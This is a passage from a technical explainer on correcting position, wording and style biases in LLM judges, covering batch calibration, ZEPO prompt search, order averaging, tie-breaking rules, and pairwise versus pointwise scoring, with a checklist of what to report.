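| Correction with human labels | Often 100 labels or more | Errors that the labels reveal | The raters' own biases |

### Contextual calibration and batch calibration

Calibration estimates how much a judge favours each label before it considers the texts, then removes that preference from its probabilities. In contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced for GPT-3, the estimate comes from a blank input such as "N/A":

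$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \frac{p(y \mid x, I)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A}, I)}$$

Under one film-review prompt, GPT-3 rated the input "N/A" 61.8% Positive. Suppose it rates a real review 60% Positive under the same prompt. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the verdict changes to Negative. In experiments that averaged the probabilities from three blank inputs, this correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

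Contextual calibration is risky for pairwise judges because it replaces both answers with the same blank. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that it lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9% on the question-answering task where two blanks produced a bias towards "yes".

Their alternative, batch calibration, replaces the blank with the average over $M$ real inputs:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid I) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i, I), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{y}\ \frac{p(y \mid x_i, I)}{\bar{p}(y \mid I)}$$

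Suppose the batch averages are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the judge gives one pair 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Without calibration, the verdict is A. Calibration divides each score by its batch average, which gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for A and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for B, so the verdict becomes B. With two answers, this correction raises the score A needs to win from 0.5 to 0.7.

Batch calibration needs no extra model calls, and about ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results. Across 13 classification tasks, it raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. The models were doing classification with solved examples in their prompts, so the gain may differ in size for judges.

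Averaging probabilities also underestimates a large lean when most pairs are easy. The offset in the earlier example was 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If the quality terms have a standard deviation of 1, the average probability of A is about 66%, which corresponds to an offset of 0.66. With a standard deviation of 3, the average is about 59%, and calibration removes only 0.37 of the 0.8. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the full offset in both cases.

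### When calibration removes a real difference

Batch calibration treats any imbalance in the batch as bias. But if the better answers mostly appear as A, the judge's average probability of 0.7 for A may reflect their quality. A pair with a probability of 0.6 for A was then probably judged correctly, and calibration introduces an error by switching the verdict to B because 0.6 is below the average.

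Assigning the letters by coin toss keeps differences in quality from distorting the bias estimate on average. Including every pair in both orders removes the distortion exactly, because the quality terms cancel out. A developer can run a few hundred pairs in both orders to estimate the correction, then judge the rest in one order.

No such remedy exists for judges that label single texts. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies are harmless and a safety judge's average probability of "safe" is 0.9. Calibration would divide each label's probability by its average. A reply with a 0.8 probability of "safe" would then score 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89 for "safe" and 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 for "unsafe", so calibration would flag it despite its 80% probability of being safe.

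Zhou and colleagues use human-labelled examples to choose how much of the correction to apply. They multiply it by a strength between −5 and 5, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full one, and keep the value that works best on those examples. This raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy only slightly, from 74.3% to 75.3%, but applying the full correction can do harm. On two paraphrase-detection tasks, it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about 3 points. An uneven mix of correct labels could cause such a loss, though Zhou and colleagues don't trace the cause.

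With more labels, a correction can also vary with the kind of pair. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) divides pairs into groups that represent known biases and compares the judge's confidence with human preferences at each confidence level within each group. Otherwise, a judge that is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others could look unbiased on average.

Correcting for features of the texts is harder than correcting for a letter, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove with a model much like the one used here:

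$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + \kappa$$

A judge's verdicts depend on each text's quality $\theta$, a feature $x$ such as how elaborate the text is, the judge's preference $c$ for that feature, and its bias $\kappa$ towards the text shown first. We can measure $\kappa$ by swapping the order of the texts. But if we add $ax$ to each text's $\theta$ and subtract $a$ from $c$, the probabilities of all the verdicts stay the same for any number $a$. So we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether elaborate answers win because the judge prefers elaboration or because they are better. In real data, collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no further information about $c$.

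A statistical correction for length or elaboration assumes that the feature is unrelated to quality. The correction helped on LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer in many pairs looks more appealing, but hurt on two other datasets. It also hurt when a simulated judge had no bias to correct, lowering the share of the best texts that the ranking recovered from 86% to 79%.

Xu and colleagues suggest testing the correction on a few texts of known quality before using it. With ten or more texts, no harmful correction passed their test in 6,000 decisions. Another solution is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, to change the feature without changing the quality.

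### When the judge returns no probabilities

Many judges return only a letter, so there is no probability to calibrate. Repeated calls can be used to estimate one, but if six of ten calls return A, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. That is too imprecise to tell whether a pair falls above or below a threshold of 70%.

For a ranking, the missing probabilities matter less if there are enough comparisons. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024), Llama2-13B compared summaries of the same article. With 48 comparisons, the correlation between its ranking and human ratings was 0.33 when the researchers fitted a standard ranking model to the verdicts alone, and 0.38 when they used the probabilities. With 240 comparisons, both methods reached 0.39.

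Labels from human raters can also help correct a judge's bias. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) turns the bare verdicts of several judges into a probability and corrects it with labelled pairs. Keeping all the judges usually worked better than dropping the least accurate ones, since a weak judge whose bias is predictable still provides information. For scores from 1 to 5, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a linear correction worked better with 100 human-scored examples, while a neural network that reshapes the whole score distribution worked better with 1,500.

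A correction made for one task may also work on another. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), an adjustment transferred from a different task improved on the unadjusted judge and was only slightly worse than one made for the task itself.

### ZEPO, a search for a balanced instruction

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed replacing the instruction rather than adjusting the verdicts. Their method, ZEPO (Zero-shot Evaluation-oriented Prompt Optimization), searches for a paraphrase of the instruction under which the judge picks A and B equally often. It needs pairs of texts but no human labels.

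1. Start with a hand-written instruction.
2. Have GPT-3.5 write five paraphrases of it.
3. Run the judge on every pair under each paraphrase.
4. Calculate the decision rate and the fairness score for each paraphrase.
5. Make the fairest paraphrase the new starting instruction and return to step 2. Stop after five rounds.

The published version of step 5 chooses only among the five new paraphrases, so a round can replace an instruction with a less fair one. Keeping the previous winner in the comparison would prevent that.

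The next table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings over eight combinations of dataset and criterion, all about summaries.

| Judge | Scoring each text alone | Pairwise, hand-written instruction | Pairwise, after ZEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

ZEPO improved 14 of the 16 results, left one unchanged and slightly lowered the other. On a set of dialogues, it raised Llama's correlation for overall quality from 0.14 to 0.46. These are large gains for a method that uses no labels, although the hand-written instructions were unusually lopsided and left much room for improvement.

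Much of the gain disappears once the judge sees both orders. The researchers tested this with Llama-3 8B on one of the summary datasets.

| Instruction | One order | Averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| After ZEPO | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Order averaging alone added 0.13, more than the 0.08 from ZEPO alone. ZEPO added only 0.03 on top of order averaging, mostly from one criterion, informativeness, where the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.72. The correlation for fluency fell slightly. The study reports no margin of error for these differences, so ZEPO's remaining benefit could be due to chance.

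On this dataset, order averaging also takes fewer model calls than ZEPO if there are fewer than 21,000 pairs to judge. It adds one call per pair, while ZEPO's search took 21,000 calls for one criterion, testing 25 paraphrases on 840 pairs each. Because that search is done only once, ZEPO takes fewer calls for a judge that will handle millions of pairs.

The search can also change the instruction's meaning, because the fairness score doesn't measure whether the meaning is preserved. The original relevance instruction penalised summaries that left out crucial details or added inaccurate ones. The winning paraphrase mentions only how closely a summary matches the main points and whether it uses similar language. Its split was almost perfectly even, but it fails the checklist for equivalent instructions. A search like this is best used to generate candidates for people to check.

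These results date from 2024, and no published study appears to compare ZEPO with later methods or to test it on current judges. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that its method outperforms three other search methods for judges of images, but ZEPO is not one of them. Comparing results across papers doesn't help much either, because papers often use different underlying models and change several other settings too, as *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) points out.

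ZEPO's tables also omit the most obvious baseline, batch calibration, which can balance the hand-written instruction's verdicts without any search. Whether ZEPO does better is untested. Searches that use human labels can optimize directly for agreement with human raters, but *When Gradients Collide* (2026) warns that the resulting prompts inherit the biases of the model and the raters, and recommends auditing them before sensitive use.

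### Averaging over instructions and both orders

A judge doesn't have to depend on a single wording. With $K$ equivalent instructions, and each pair shown in both orders, the support for text 1 is

$$s = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\,p(A \mid \text{text 1 first}, I_k) + p(B \mid \text{text 2 first}, I_k)\,\right]$$

and text 1 wins if $s$ is above 0.5. This takes $2K$ calls per pair. For 10,000 pairs, one instruction in both orders needs 20,000 calls, and five instructions in both orders need 100,000.

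Averaging over both orders of each pair cancels a judge's preference for one letter, even when that preference varies from pair to pair, which batch calibration cannot do. Averaging over instructions reduces biases specific to one wording. If those biases are independent, using five instructions cuts their typical size to 45% of the original, and using ten cuts it to 32%. Averaging over instructions does not reduce a preference that all the wordings share, such as one for longer texts.

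People who only want an overall win rate can get much of the benefit of repeated calls without extra calls by randomly choosing an instruction and an order for the two responses in each pair. The individual verdicts remain unreliable, but their biases tend to cancel in the total. When individual verdicts are used as training labels or to decide what happens to a piece of content, only repeated calls can improve them.

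With four calls per pair, a developer can use two instructions with the texts in both orders, or four instructions with one order each. Feng and colleagues show that four instructions are better when wording affects the judge's preference between the texts more than it affects the judge's order bias. In practice the choice rarely matters much, since in ten settings the design they picked in advance came within 1.77 percentage points of either alternative.

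They also measured the bias that remains in recent judges after order averaging. TrustJudge, which averages label probabilities over both orders, raised accuracy and eliminated contradictions between orders. But changing the instruction still changed about 2.4% of verdicts for Qwen3.6-27B and 4.2% for Gemma4-31B, not counting changes due to chance. These judges seem much less dependent on wording than Llama-3 8B was in 2024, although the two studies use different measures.

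### Ties and the rule that breaks them

When a judge returns only letters, there are no probabilities to average, so evaluators usually take a vote instead. Position bias then tends to produce ties. For example, if a judge always picks the text shown first, running two instructions in both orders gives each text two votes.

When a judge picks the same letter in both orders, each text gets one vote, and averaging the judge's probabilities often breaks the tie. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 90% when text 1 is A and 70% when text 2 is A. Text 1 then gets 90% in the first order and 30% in the second, for an average of 60%, so it wins.

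Feng and colleagues collected 320 four-call votes from Qwen3.6-27B on 40 pairs at each of several temperatures. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0, the share of votes split two against two rose from 19.06% to 38.75%. At temperature zero, position caused nearly all ties. In 905 of 929 such ties across several datasets, all four calls chose the text shown first.

The effect on accuracy depends on how the tie rule treats these cases.

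| Rule for a two-two tie | Estimated change in accuracy when the temperature falls from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|
| Leave undecided, which never counts as correct | −1.88 points |
| Toss a fair coin | +7.97 points |

The votes are identical in both rows. A coin toss gets half the ties right, so it adds 9.84 points, half of the 19.69-point increase in ties. The interval for that shift runs from 1.68 to 18.01. The intervals for both accuracy changes include zero, so the data don't establish whether the lower temperature helped under either rule. But they show that the tie rule alone can reverse the sign of an estimate.

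Leaving ties undecided has advantages that can't be seen from accuracy alone. Under that rule, the lower temperature reduced wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points and increased undecided pairs by 14.7 points. This trade-off may be useful to someone who can send undecided pairs to a human rater.

A majority vote over several calls can be less accurate than a single call if ties don't count as correct. Suppose a judge picks the better text every time when that text comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. A single call in random order is right 60% of the time. With two calls in each order, the majority is right only 36% of the time, and the vote is tied the other 64%. Breaking ties with a coin toss raises accuracy to 68%.

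The same problem appeared in a test on 120 new pairs, where four-call votes were less accurate than single calls if ties stayed undecided. Using earlier measurements to choose between the two was 5.89 points more accurate than making the opposite choice, on average over five settings. Over a wider set of eight settings, it was only 0.88 points more accurate than always using a single call.

### Pairwise judgment or scores

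A developer can also have the judge score each text alone, so that the instructions cannot bias it toward the first text or toward the label A or B. Scoring also seems to make a judge harder to distract.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models as judges on pairs of chatbot answers. They recorded which answer each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly and about 9% when it scored them separately. The direct-comparison figures combine both answer orders, so position bias doesn't explain the gap.

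In a second test, judges had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed all of them and differed only in style. When judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the two directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although ties were allowed. Direct comparison seems to push a judge to find a difference, and style may be the only one available.

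Part of the apparent advantage arises because a judge with only seven possible scores will overlook small differences, including real ones. The study also left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position bias, and its largest judges date from 2024. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for elaboration in cheap judges but none in the most capable ones, so the gap between the two formats may be smaller with current models.

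Scores also depend more on the wording of the instruction than pairwise verdicts do. In *JudgeSense*, rewording changed far more verdicts on the five-point coherence task than on either pairwise task, and reordering a rubric changed many of the scores that Li and colleagues collected. Bias is also harder to detect in scores. An unbiased judge should pick text A about half the time when the order is random, but there is no similar baseline for an average score. Scoring is therefore the better choice when the texts differ in style and the criterion has a checkable answer, such as whether a reply followed instructions. Pairwise judgment in both orders suits close comparisons of texts with a similar style.

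Combining separate analysis with direct comparison may keep some of the advantages of both. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) had judges analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), Llama-3.1-8B was right on 61.4% of the hardest pairs in LLMBar with a plain comparison, 50.5% when it reasoned about both answers together, and 70.8% when it analysed them separately first. On ordinary chatbot answers, the hybrid also did better than scoring alone.

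### Choosing a correction

The cheapest steps come first, and each later one is worth taking only if a problem remains.

1. Assign the letters A and B at random, whatever else you do.
2. Run a few hundred pairs in both orders and repeat one of the runs. If the decision rate is close to 50% for each kind of material, and swapping the texts changes few more verdicts than repeating the prompt does, leave the judge as it is.
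3. If there is a lean, use order averaging. Average the probabilities if the judge returns them. Otherwise count votes, and fix the tie rule before looking at the results.
4. If a second call per pair costs too much and the judge returns probabilities, use batch calibration with a correction estimated from pairs in both orders.
5. Try two or three other instructions that human readers accept as equivalent. If many verdicts still change, beyond what repeated calls would produce, average over the instructions.
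6. If style seems to sway the judge, compare its verdicts with those from separate scores or separate analyses.
7. Test the chosen correction against human judgments before relying on it.

Step 7 requires labels only for pairs where the correction changes the verdict, because accuracy can't change on the others. If the correction changes 30 verdicts out of 300, raters need to judge only those 30 pairs, without knowing which version of the judge chose which text. If they agree with the corrected verdict on at least 21 of the 30, the result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.043). An even split would mean that the correction makes the judge look more balanced without making it more accurate.

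### What to report

Readers need six things to assess a result that depends on a judge.

- **Exact instruction:** the full prompt, including the layout and the allowed answers, with the model version and temperature.
- **Alternatives tried:** how many other wordings the developers tested and how they chose the final one.
- **Decision rates:** the rate under each instruction and for each kind of material, with the number of pairs.
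- **Repeat agreement:** how often the identical prompt produced the same verdict.
- **Order handling:** whether the order was fixed, random or averaged, and what happened to ties.
- **Human agreement on held-out items:** agreement on pairs that played no part in choosing the instruction or the correction, next to the agreement between human raters on the same pairs.
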